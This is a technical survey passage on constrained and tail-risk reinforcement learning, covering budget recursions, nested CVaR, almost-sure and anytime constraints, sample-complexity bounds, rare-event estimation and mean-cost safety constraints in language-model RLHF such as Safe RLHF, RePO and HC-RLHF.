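One way to restore consistency is to carry the limit along as part of the state. Suppose the robot has a budget $b$ for its expected future cost. When it takes an action with cost $c$, it also assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state, subject to

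$$c + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \;\le\; b .$$

If the policy stays within each of these budgets, it also stays within $b$. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) uses the undiscounted version of this rule, and Chow and Pavone use a similar one for more general risk measures. Their policy remains optimal later in the episode if the later problem uses the assigned budget instead of the original cap.

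*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates the next budget from learned estimates of expected cost. If $V(s')$ is the expected cost from the next state and $Q(s,a)$ the expected cost of taking action $a$ now, the update is

$$b_{s'} = V(s') + \frac{b - Q(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

Each next state receives a budget equal to its own expected cost plus an equal share of any unspent budget. In the coin-toss example nothing is unspent, so aisle A receives a budget of 0 and aisle B a budget of 2. Each budget now covers the expected cost in its aisle, but the robot in aisle B is no safer. The lottery example has the same problem. Chow and Pavone say the optimum is to save after either a win or a loss, with an average satisfaction of 12. But their equations also allow a budget of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, which raises the average to 14 and bankrupts every winner.

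To protect the later states, the designer has to impose the original cap, $V(s) \le d$, in every state the robot can reach. Markov's inequality then applies at every step, so whatever has happened so far, the discounted cost from that step on reaches $\ell$ with probability at most $d/\ell$. This cap excludes the coin-toss policy. It also excludes the policy that works without incident and then falls at step 459, because that policy's expected cost is already above 1 at step 1.

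The requirement is severe when failures are permanent. A fallen robot has an expected cost of 100, so a policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall exceeds the cap in the fallen state. If the designer exempts the states after a fall, the cap limits the probability of a fall at any single step to 1%, however late the step.

### Nested risk measures

CVaR has its own consistency problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to aisle A, where its cost is 20, 0 or 0, or to aisle B, where its cost is 11, 9 or 9, with equal probabilities within each aisle. At $\varepsilon = 2/3$, the CVaR is 10 in both aisles. Before the toss, though, the worst two-thirds of outcomes are 20, 11, 9 and 9, with a mean of 12.25. A CVaR limit of 10 therefore rejects a policy that is acceptable in every state the robot can reach next. Chow and Pavone describe a similar case and cite Shapiro's result that the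 mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that avoid such conflicts.

A *static* risk measure applies once, to the whole return. A *nested* measure applies a one-step measure $\rho$ again at every step:

$$\rho\Big(c_0 + \gamma\,\rho\big(c_1 + \gamma\,\rho(c_2 + \cdots)\big)\Big) ,$$

where each $\rho$ uses the information available at that step. Ruszczyński developed this construction for MDPs in 2010. It is consistent in the following sense: if one stream of costs looks no riskier than another from some later step, and the two are identical until then, it looks no riskier now.

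The disadvantage is that a nested CVaR can become more cautious with each added step. The CVaR at $\varepsilon$ is the highest mean obtainable by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most $1/\varepsilon$. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) states the general theorem that every coherent one-step measure is a worst-case mean over some set of probability distributions. A nested CVaR allows this reweighting at each of $T$ steps, so it can multiply the probability of a path by up to $(1/\varepsilon)^T$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this factor is 400 after two steps and about $10^{13}$ after ten.

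For example, if a cost of 100 occurs only after two independent accidents in a row, each with probability 0.05, the static CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 5, but the nested CVaR is 100, the same as if both accidents were certain. Small risks repeated over a long episode have a similar effect. For the robot that brushes a shelf independently with probability 0.01 at each step, the nested CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 20, although the static CVaR is at most 4.1. The gambling policy also has a nested CVaR of 20, so a limit on nested CVaR either allows both policies or rules out both.

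However, a nested CVaR is not always more cautious than a static one. In the two-aisle example, the nested CVaR is 10, because both aisles have a CVaR of 10, while the static CVaR is 12.25. A limit on the nested CVaR therefore does not guarantee the same limit on the static CVaR. In general, the nested CVaR is at least the mean and at most the static CVaR at level $\varepsilon^T$. Because it is at least the mean, the static CVaR is at most $1/\varepsilon$ times the nested CVaR when costs are non-negative.

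Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give conditions under which a consistent measure always overestimates or always underestimates an inconsistent one, and study the smallest factor that closes the gap. They show that using a conditional mean at any stage gives a consistent lower bound. In the example, taking the mean within each aisle and the CVaR across aisles gives a lower bound of 8.9, and taking the worst case within each aisle instead gives an upper bound of 17.8. In two-period problems, they find that the best lower bounds are always tighter than the best upper bounds, but a designer who needs a guarantee has to use an upper bound.

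Optimizing a policy under nested limits is also hard. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) use nested CVaR and nested EVaR for both the objective and the constraints, and test their method on a simulated planetary rover. For general coherent measures, their optimization problem gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk, and this bound does not guarantee that the policy derived from the solution meets the limits. If $\rho$ is the ordinary mean, the problem becomes a linear program and the bound is exact.

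### Checking an almost-sure limit at every step

Conflicts between the start and later states disappear if the limit must hold in every possible episode, because a cheap episode can no longer compensate for an expensive one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn such a limit on the total into a check at each step. They use the same recursion as for the allowance in the CVaR problem, but the balance starts at the cap:

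$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma} , \qquad z_0 = d .$$

The balance $z_t$ is the part of the cap $d$ remaining before step $t$, divided by $\gamma^t$. If costs are never negative, this remainder can only fall, so $C \le d$ exactly when the balance never drops below 0. The constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the robot observes $z_t$ as part of its state and receives an infinite penalty when the balance becomes negative. This changes only the environment, so a designer can use any standard learning algorithm. A policy trained with random starting balances can work for several caps.

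A learner cannot work with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a finite number $n$. They prove that the optimal values converge to those of the exact problem as $n$ grows. For any fixed $n$, though, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. If a violation brings a total penalty of 1,000 and has a probability of 0.001, it reduces the expected reward by 1, so a shortcut that risks it is still worth taking if it otherwise adds more than 1 to the expected reward.

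Under the steady policy, the balance stays at 1 forever, since $(1 - 0.01)/0.99 = 1$. Under the gambling policy, a fall reduces it to 0 after one step and to about $-1$ after two. A robot that incurs no cost sees its balance grow by about 1% per step, and after 459 steps it is large enough to cover a permanent fall. To prevent this, the designer can stop the balance from rising above the original cap:

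$$z_{t+1} = \min\Big\{d,\; \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}\Big\} .$$

If the balance stays non-negative under this rule, the discounted cost from every step onwards is at most $d$, and the steady policy still passes.

### When no policy can meet the limit

An almost-sure limit is infeasible if every policy has some chance of exceeding it, however small. The smallest budget that is certain to suffice from state $s$ satisfies

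$$D(s) = \min_a \; \max_{(c,\,s')} \big\{c + \gamma D(s')\big\} ,$$

where the maximum is over every cost and next state that can occur with positive probability. A policy that meets the limit exists exactly when $D(s_0) \le d$ for every possible starting state.

If the robot can always stay in a wide aisle at no cost, $D$ is 0 there. If it has a 0.01 probability of brushing a shelf at every step on every route, $D$ is 100, because an unbroken run of contacts is possible. $D$ would still be 100 if the probability were one in a billion. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are impossible, but not how likely the others are.

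That is difficult for physical systems. The convergence theorem of Sootla and colleagues covers transitions with Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. If such noise can push the robot into a shelf from anywhere, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit. A learner with a finite penalty will still return a policy, but it only trades reward against violations. The designer then needs a chance constraint or a higher cap.

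### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version for costs that may be negative. An *anytime constraint* requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability 1. For an electric car, using energy is a cost and charging is a negative cost. A trip can fail because the battery runs flat before the car reaches the charging station, even if the trip's net energy use is less than the battery holds. For non-negative costs, an anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total.

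McMahan and Zhu prove that policies optimized under expectation or chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by any amount. Tightening the budget until such a policy complies can reduce its reward by any amount. The best policy must track the accumulated cost but never needs to randomize. An action is safe for now if none of its possible costs would exceed the remaining budget. Unless a zero-cost action is always available, a series of such actions can lead to a state where no action is safe, so the planner must also look ahead.

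Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. With two or more constraints, finding even one policy that meets them all is NP-hard. As with chance constraints, the exact method is practical when costs are small whole numbers.

For other costs, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a grid. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most a tolerance that the designer chooses. The running time is polynomial if the largest cost is not too large compared with the budget or the size of the problem. If no overrun is acceptable, the designer can subtract the tolerance from the budget beforehand. The policy may then earn much less, because the best reward can drop suddenly when the budget shrinks. For example, a budget of 3.99 rules out a delivery that costs 4.

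In the tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, and the rounded method took 2 seconds for 100 steps with a tolerance of 10%. The budgets were too large to exceed, which maximized the number of possible totals. The tests therefore measure speed but not how well the methods handle a tight budget.

McMahan extends the approximation to expectation and chance constraints, and to combinations of a fixed number of constraints. The policy again earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most the tolerance. According to McMahan, this is the first polynomial-time guarantee for chance constraints, but it is of little use for rare events. If the permitted violation probability is 0.001, a meaningful guarantee needs a tolerance of 0.001 or less. When the state includes the accumulated cost, the bound on the running time grows with the ninth power of one over the tolerance,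 so reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by $10^{18}$. Actual running times may grow more slowly.

These methods produce a policy that stays within the budget after planning or training. McMahan and Zhu leave open how to stay within it during learning. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) addresses a simpler problem with no states, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and costs. Its algorithm skips a round whenever the next choice could break the limit, and it uses slightly less than the full budget so that it rarely has to skip. In simulations, it collected considerably more reward than simple adaptations of algorithms designed for a limit on total cost only. The approach requires the option to skip, which a robot halfway down a ramp may not have.

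## How well can a tail guarantee be checked with limited data or an imperfect model?

A designer usually has to estimate the distribution of $C$ from test episodes or a model. With testing alone, the designer needs about three million episodes without a failure to show that failures happen in at most one episode in a million. Some methods need far fewer episodes, but they rely on assumptions about the tail, the simulator or old data, and those assumptions are hard to check because failures are rare.

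### Confidence and violation probability

A claim about the tail of a learned policy involves two probabilities. The violation probability $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an episode of a given policy goes badly. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance that the training data were misleading, in which case the claim may be false.

The safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits only the mean cost, and the only probability in it is the $2\delta$ chance that the guarantee fails. One $\delta$ covers the case where the learned model's error bars miss the true dynamics, and the other covers the case where none of the sampled models is close to the true dynamics.

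The two probabilities also have different consequences. Suppose a company installs one learned policy on 1,000 robots, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With 99% confidence, at most one shift in a thousand goes badly on average. In the remaining 1% of cases, the claim may be wrong for every robot in every shift. The chance that a new shift goes badly is at most $\delta + \varepsilon = 1.1\%$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ further would hardly change this bound. Reducing $\delta$ usually takes little extra data, because the amount required typically grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$.

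"With high probability" can also refer to uncertainty about the problem itself. *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2025) treats the costs and transition probabilities as random and requires the expected discounted costs to stay within their limits with a chosen probability. That probability is taken over the possible versions of the robot's world. Within each version, the limit still applies only to the mean cost, so the gambling policy can satisfy it.

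### How many clean episodes?

If each episode goes badly with probability $p$, independently, then $n$ episodes in a row are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, a clean test rules out every $p$ for which this number is below 0.05, which leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln 20}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n} .$$

A hundred clean shifts therefore support an upper bound of only 3%. The gambling policy, which falls in 1% of shifts, has a 37% chance of completing 100 shifts without a fall. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean shifts, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single robot working one shift a day would need about 8,200 years to complete three million shifts, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about eight. One failure in $n$ shifts raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

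The same rule also bounds severity if the designer knows the largest possible cost. Suppose no episode can cost more than 100, and 300 test episodes all cost 0. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of episodes have any cost, so the mean is at most 1 and the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is at most 20. Even the ordinary cap on the mean therefore takes hundreds of episodes to verify when a rare fall could account for all of the cost.

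The rule requires test episodes that are independent and resemble the ones in deployment. A thousand shifts on the same dry floor provide little evidence about wet floors. The designer must also fix the policy before the test. If 100 candidate policies each get $n$ episodes and the designer picks one with a clean record, that record may be due to luck, and the bound becomes $\ln(100/0.05)/n$, or about $7.6/n$. Kim and Jang prove a bound on the violation probability that covers every strategy their method admits, whatever the cost distribution. Their bound also grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. When the data are records of past decisions, such as medical treatments, the bound also depends on whether one can infer from those records what a different strategy would have cost.

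### How much data does learning take?

Learning a policy takes more data than checking one, because the learner has to compare many policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) bounds how much data is needed to learn a policy under an expected-cost limit. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, then solves the estimated problem with a slightly adjusted limit.

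Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\Delta$ the allowed shortfall in reward. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the required sample sizes are as follows.

| Requirement on the mean cost | Samples |
|---|---|
| At most $d + \Delta$ | $SA\,/\,\big((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2\big)$ |
| At most $d$ | $SA\,/\,\big((1-\gamma)^5\Delta^2\zeta^2\big)$ |

Here $\zeta$ is the *Slater constant*, the distance between the cap and the lowest mean cost any policy can achieve. The first number is the same as for an MDP without a cap. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than the second number in the worst case.

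A rough calculation explains the difference between the two rows. To be sure of meeting the cap exactly, the learner must aim slightly below it. Tightening the cap by one unit can reduce the reward by up to $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, so to lose at most $\Delta$ the learner can tighten it by only $(1-\gamma)\zeta\Delta$. It must then estimate the mean cost to that accuracy. Replacing $\Delta$ in the first row with $(1-\gamma)\zeta\Delta$ gives the second.

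For the warehouse robot, costs are never negative, so $\zeta$ cannot exceed $d = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the strict version then needs at least 10,000 times as many samples as the lenient one. For $\ell = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the crude rule $d = \varepsilon\ell$ lowers the cap to 0.01, which raises the strict bound by another factor of 10,000. A designer who can accept less reward can use fewer samples by running the lenient version with a cap of $d/2$ and a permitted excess of $d/2$.

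A real robot has no such simulator and learns only about the states it reaches. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that learning this way need not be harder. For episodes of $H$ steps, its learner needs about $SAH^3/\Delta^2$ episodes in the lenient version and $SAH^5/(\Delta^2\zeta^2)$ in the strict one. To encourage exploration, the learner raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of actions it has tried less often. The paper measures safety during training by adding up each episode's mean cost minus the limit, so a cautious policy in one episode can offset a reckless one in another. For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also gives a strict bound that grows with $1/(\Delta^2\zeta^2)$.

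These results concern only the mean. For CVaR, the data requirement also depends on $\varepsilon$. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study a learner that tries to find the policy with the best CVaR of the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They measure its *regret*, the sum over $K$ episodes of the gap between the best CVaR and that of the policy in use. In the worst case, no learner can keep the regret below the order of

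$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\varepsilon}} .$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average gap per episode, and reducing that gap to $\Delta$ takes about $SA/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$ episodes. A tail fraction ten times smaller therefore needs ten times as much data, consistent with the $1/(\varepsilon N)$ relative variance of CVaR estimates.

The proof uses pairs of options that look almost alike. Suppose the robot falls in 1% of shifts on one ramp and 0.9% on another. Their CVaRs at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ are 100 and 90, but telling the ramps apart takes on the order of 10,000 shifts on each.

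Wang and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, adds the remaining budget to the state and favors actions with uncertain outcomes. It matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if returns have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum. Neither the steady nor the gambling policy satisfies this condition. Without it, their regret bound is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which corresponds to a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ in the number of episodes. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) claims to remove the continuity assumption for the leading term of the regret.

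A low-regret learner produces a sequence of policies, and Wang and colleagues suggest using a uniform mixture of them as the final policy, but a mixture can have a worse CVaR than any of its members. For example, the gambling policy and a policy that always costs 20 both have a CVaR of 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose between them, the CVaR is 28.

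### Getting more out of fewer episodes

*Rare-event simulation* makes failures more common in a simulator and corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose a robot hits someone only if three independent faults occur in the same shift, each with probability 1%. The true probability is one in a million, and ordinary simulation would need about 100 million shifts to estimate it to within 10%. If the designer raises each fault's probability to 50%, one simulated shift in eight ends in a collision. Each collision counts with weight $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$, and 700 shifts give the same accuracy.

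The result depends on how the simulator models the faults occurring together. If a wet floor causes all three faults at once, the true probability could be as high as 1%, ten thousand times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

*Off-policy estimation* evaluates a new policy using episodes recorded under an older one. Each episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) applies this to problems with a single decision. It estimates the distribution of outcomes and a confidence band around it, from which the designer can compute many risk measures at once.

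The band is less informative in the tail of the distribution than in the middle. Even with 10,000 episodes of the new policy itself, a standard 95% Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) band leaves every probability uncertain by 1.4 percentage points. For costs up to 100, that can change the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ by 27. The error bounds in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* do not cover VaR, which can jump after a tiny change in the distribution. For example, the gambling policy's VaR is 0 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but 100 when $\varepsilon$ is slightly smaller.

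Long episodes make the weights extremely uneven. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, while the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An episode that follows the new policy's more likely action at every step gets a weight of about 127,000, and most others get a weight near zero. Roughly 20,000 recorded episodes then give about as much information as one episode of the new policy. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the problem with a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from a learned model of the returns and uses the weighted episodes to correct it. They also prove lower limits on the error of any such method, and their own error bounds match these limits up to a constant factor. If the old policy never took the ramp, no method of this kind can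 estimate the ramp's risk from the recorded episodes, so the estimate has to come from the model.

*Extreme-value extrapolation* fits a curve, often the generalised Pareto distribution, to the worst observed outcomes and extends it to outcomes not yet seen. It works best when each test gives a graded result instead of a yes or no. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the *elicitation probability* of each test query, which is the chance that the query produces a given unwanted behavior. The paper fits extreme-value distributions to these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows as more people use the model.

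To see how this saves data, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, one in 1,000 above $10^{-5}$ and one in 10,000 above $10^{-4}$. If the pattern continues, one in a million has a probability above 1%. A test with 10,000 queries can reveal this pattern even if the behavior never appears in the test.

The forecast fails if the pattern changes beyond the observed range or if users ask different questions from those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* lists possible improvements: better checks of the fit, estimates of the forecast's uncertainty, and tests of whether the queries capture the tail. It also suggests drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, and updating the forecast during deployment. Searching directly for queries that trigger the behavior has different weaknesses, since it may find cases too rare to arise in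 practice or miss cases that do arise.

For the warehouse robot, the closest equivalent of an elicitation probability is a measure of near misses, such as the shortest distance to a person during a shift. The gambling policy has no near misses because its cost is either 0 or 100, so if the cost of 100 never occurs in a test, there is no data from which to extrapolate its probability.

### Tail limits in tree search

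Zhang and colleagues build an estimate of the tail into a planner. *Monte Carlo tree search* simulates many possible futures from the current state, stores the results in a tree and runs more simulations on promising branches. Their version, CVaR-MCTS, scores an action by its estimated reward plus a bonus if the planner has rarely tried it. It then subtracts a penalty that depends on how far a cautious estimate of the action's CVaR exceeds the remaining cost budget.

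Their first theorem says that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most $\Delta$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided the planner has visited each node at least

$$N = \frac{4\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}$$

times, where $K$ is the number of cost limits. For one limit with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = \delta = 0.05$, this is about 590,000 visits. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 59 million.

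The proof does not quite establish this. It measures costs per step instead of per episode, and it sets the number of visits equal to the number of steps in the plan, which is an unrelated quantity. For independent episodes of a fixed policy, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the DKW inequality gives a formula of the same form that requires an eighth as many samples. But a tree search changes its policy as it learns, so its simulations are not independent episodes of a fixed policy.

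A second version, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the simulator by adding a margin of $k/(\varepsilon\sqrt{N})$ to the estimated CVaR, where the designer chooses $k$. The stated guarantee relies on a lemma about the estimate's accuracy that is false when failures are rare. Suppose an episode costs 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 1. According to the lemma, an estimate from 100 simulations is off by more than 0.3 at most once in 5,000 attempts. But 37% of such samples contain no failure, and the estimate is then 0 instead of 1.

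The added margin can cover this sampling error for independent simulations of a fixed policy, but the margin is large. At 95% confidence and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it falls below the largest possible cost only after about 18,000 simulations.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven methods in a simulator with four traffic scenes, over 30 runs each. W-MCTS had the highest reward and the lowest CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes in every scene. On the highway, its reward was 0.84 and its CVaR was 0.24. CVaR-MCTS had a reward of 0.76 and a CVaR of 0.30, and ordinary tree search had a reward of 0.41 and a CVaR of 0.70.

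These results support the ranking of the methods better than they support the guarantee. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps of an episode. If the reported CVaRs are totals, every method was far below the limit, including those with no tail constraint. If they are averages per step, no method met the limit in any scene. The experiments also tested no tail smaller than the worst 10% of episodes, and a moderate sample contains many episodes from a tail that large.

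### When the model is wrong

A CVaR limit also gives some protection against a wrong model, because CVaR is the highest mean that can result from making episodes up to $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely. As a formula, this *dual form* of CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \max_w \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}[w\,C] \;:\; 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\;\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1 \Big\} .$$

Here $w$ is the factor by which an episode's probability changes. So if $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$ in the model, the real mean cost is at most $d$ as long as no set of episodes is more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as the model predicts.

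At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, reweighting can raise the gambling policy's probability of a fall from 0.01 to 0.2, which gives a mean cost of 20. Reweighting cannot change the steady policy's mean cost, because every episode under that policy has a cost of 1. The table compares these values with the results under four errors in the model.

| What the model gets wrong | True mean cost | CVaR in the model | Does the CVaR bound hold? |
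|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp causes a fall in 3% of shifts, not 1% | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| The ramp causes a fall in 30% of shifts, not 1% | 30 | 20 | No, the error exceeds a factor of 20 |
| The narrow aisle costs 0.02 per step, not 0.01 | 2 | 1 | No, the model excludes this cost |
| In 2% of shifts, the narrow aisle traps the robot from the start, at a cost of 100 | 2.98 | 1 | No, the model excludes this failure |

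In the last two rows, the model assigns the true outcome zero probability, which stays zero when multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$. The steady policy has the lowest possible CVaR for its mean, but that does not protect against a failure the designer left out of the model.

The factor of $1/\varepsilon$ applies to a whole episode, and small errors multiply over its steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the factor is 20, which covers a model that understates transition probabilities by up to 3% at each of 100 steps, or 0.3% at each of 1,000. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Chow and others that expresses the same idea by showing that CVaR equals the mean under the worst change to the transition probabilities within a certain set.

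To protect the tail as well as the mean, the designer has to evaluate the model's CVaR at a smaller tail fraction. If no episode is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in reality as in the model, the true CVaR at $\varepsilon$ is at most the model's CVaR at $\varepsilon/\kappa$. For the gambling policy with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 5$, this bound is the model's CVaR at 0.01, which is 100.

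The *Wasserstein distance*, which Zhang and colleagues use for W-MCTS, can account for outcomes that the model excludes. It is the smallest average amount by which costs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between the model and reality is at most $r$, their CVaRs differ by at most $r/\varepsilon$. If the ramp never causes a fall in the model, the gambling policy's true distribution is at a distance of $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ from the modelled one, so the bound on the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 20, which equals the true value. But the designer needs to know $r$, which can't be estimated from a model without falls.

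*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles model error by sampling many possible versions of the dynamics and requiring the mean cost to stay below a tightened cap in each. *Scenario optimization*, an older method, also enforces the limit on sampled models, but its guarantee covers only models from the distribution it samples. The newer paper's theorem covers a single fixed but unknown system, provided that the system's distance from the initial model has a known bound and the designer starts with a policy that is safe for all dynamics within that bound. The amount of tightening grows with the square of the episode length. The theorem can require a very large number of samples, though the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice. In tests with a remote-controlled race car, the method used a group of neural networks in place of the theorem's models and kept the average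 cost within its limit throughout learning. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. These tests covered three training runs and measured mean cost, so they give no evidence about rare crashes.

For failures that no model includes, the designer has to rely on tests in the real environment and the $3/n$ rule. After 3,000 shifts without such a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the probability of one is at most 0.1% per shift. At a cost of up to 100 each, these failures can add at most 0.1 to the mean and 2 to the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they can add up to 100 to the CVaR.

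## What have expected-cost and tail-risk limits achieved in language-model training?

Training with a limit on mean cost has made language models with a few billion parameters give far fewer harmful answers. But a model can meet the limit and still answer some prompts harmfully if its other answers are harmless enough to bring down the mean. Newer methods that target the tail of the cost distribution have brought moderate further gains in tests. All these methods measure harm with a second trained model, so their guarantees apply to that model's scores, not to harm itself.

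### How Safe RLHF works

Developers commonly train chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model* that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to a *reference model*, usually the version from before this stage of training.

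Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model*, which gives positive scores to answers it classifies as harmful and negative scores to the rest.

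Here an episode is one prompt and one answer. The cost model scores the finished answer, so $C$ is simply that score, and the discount factor plays no real part. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at most 0. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, they limited the mean instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[C(x,y)\big] \;\le\; d ,$$

where $x$ is a random prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and the designer sets $d$, for example to 0. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty on cost during training.

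Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The limit was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round brought new human labels, and from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. In a separate comparison, though, adjusting the multiplier worked better than any of seven fixed penalties.

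### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Harmless answers can have negative scores, which offset the positive scores of harmful ones, like the robot's credits for clearing debris. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *safety compensation*. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and 5. The mean of −2.5 meets a cap of 0, although the second answer is harmful.

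With these two scores, up to two-thirds of all answers could be harmful without the mean exceeding the cap of 0. If harmful answers scored 90 instead, up to a tenth could be harmful. With harmful answers scoring 5, lowering the cap to −8 would cut their permitted share to 13%. But the model could also meet the lower cap by making harmless answers even more cautious, which lowers the mean without preventing any harm.

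Peng and colleagues propose RePO, which replaces the score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ so that harmless answers cannot offset harmful ones. The mean of $\max(C, 0)$ is 0 only if no answer has a positive score. RePO raises the penalty while harmful answers remain, up to a fixed maximum. As in Sauté RL, a finite penalty does not guarantee that every answer is safe.

| Model and training | Mean cost score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
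|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had a mean score far below 0, but 23% of its answers were unsafe even according to the cost model. The Llama rows give the cleaner comparison, because the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF was an existing public model. The last two columns mostly use different prompts, so the gap between them does not measure how often GPT-4 and the cost model disagree.

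Peng and colleagues also started training from a model whose mean was already below 0, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the mean limit did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. This is the clearest evidence for compensation, because a limit that the model already meets creates no incentive for further improvement.

### Testing the mean on new prompts

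Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the rest under a tightened cost limit. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from the model's answers to the held-out prompts. If the bound exceeds the original limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. They report that HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability in experiments with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

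HC-RLHF's high-confidence safety guarantee concerns only the mean cost, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as replacing the limit on the mean. In this guarantee, $\delta$ is the chance that the test passes a model whose mean cost exceeds the cap.

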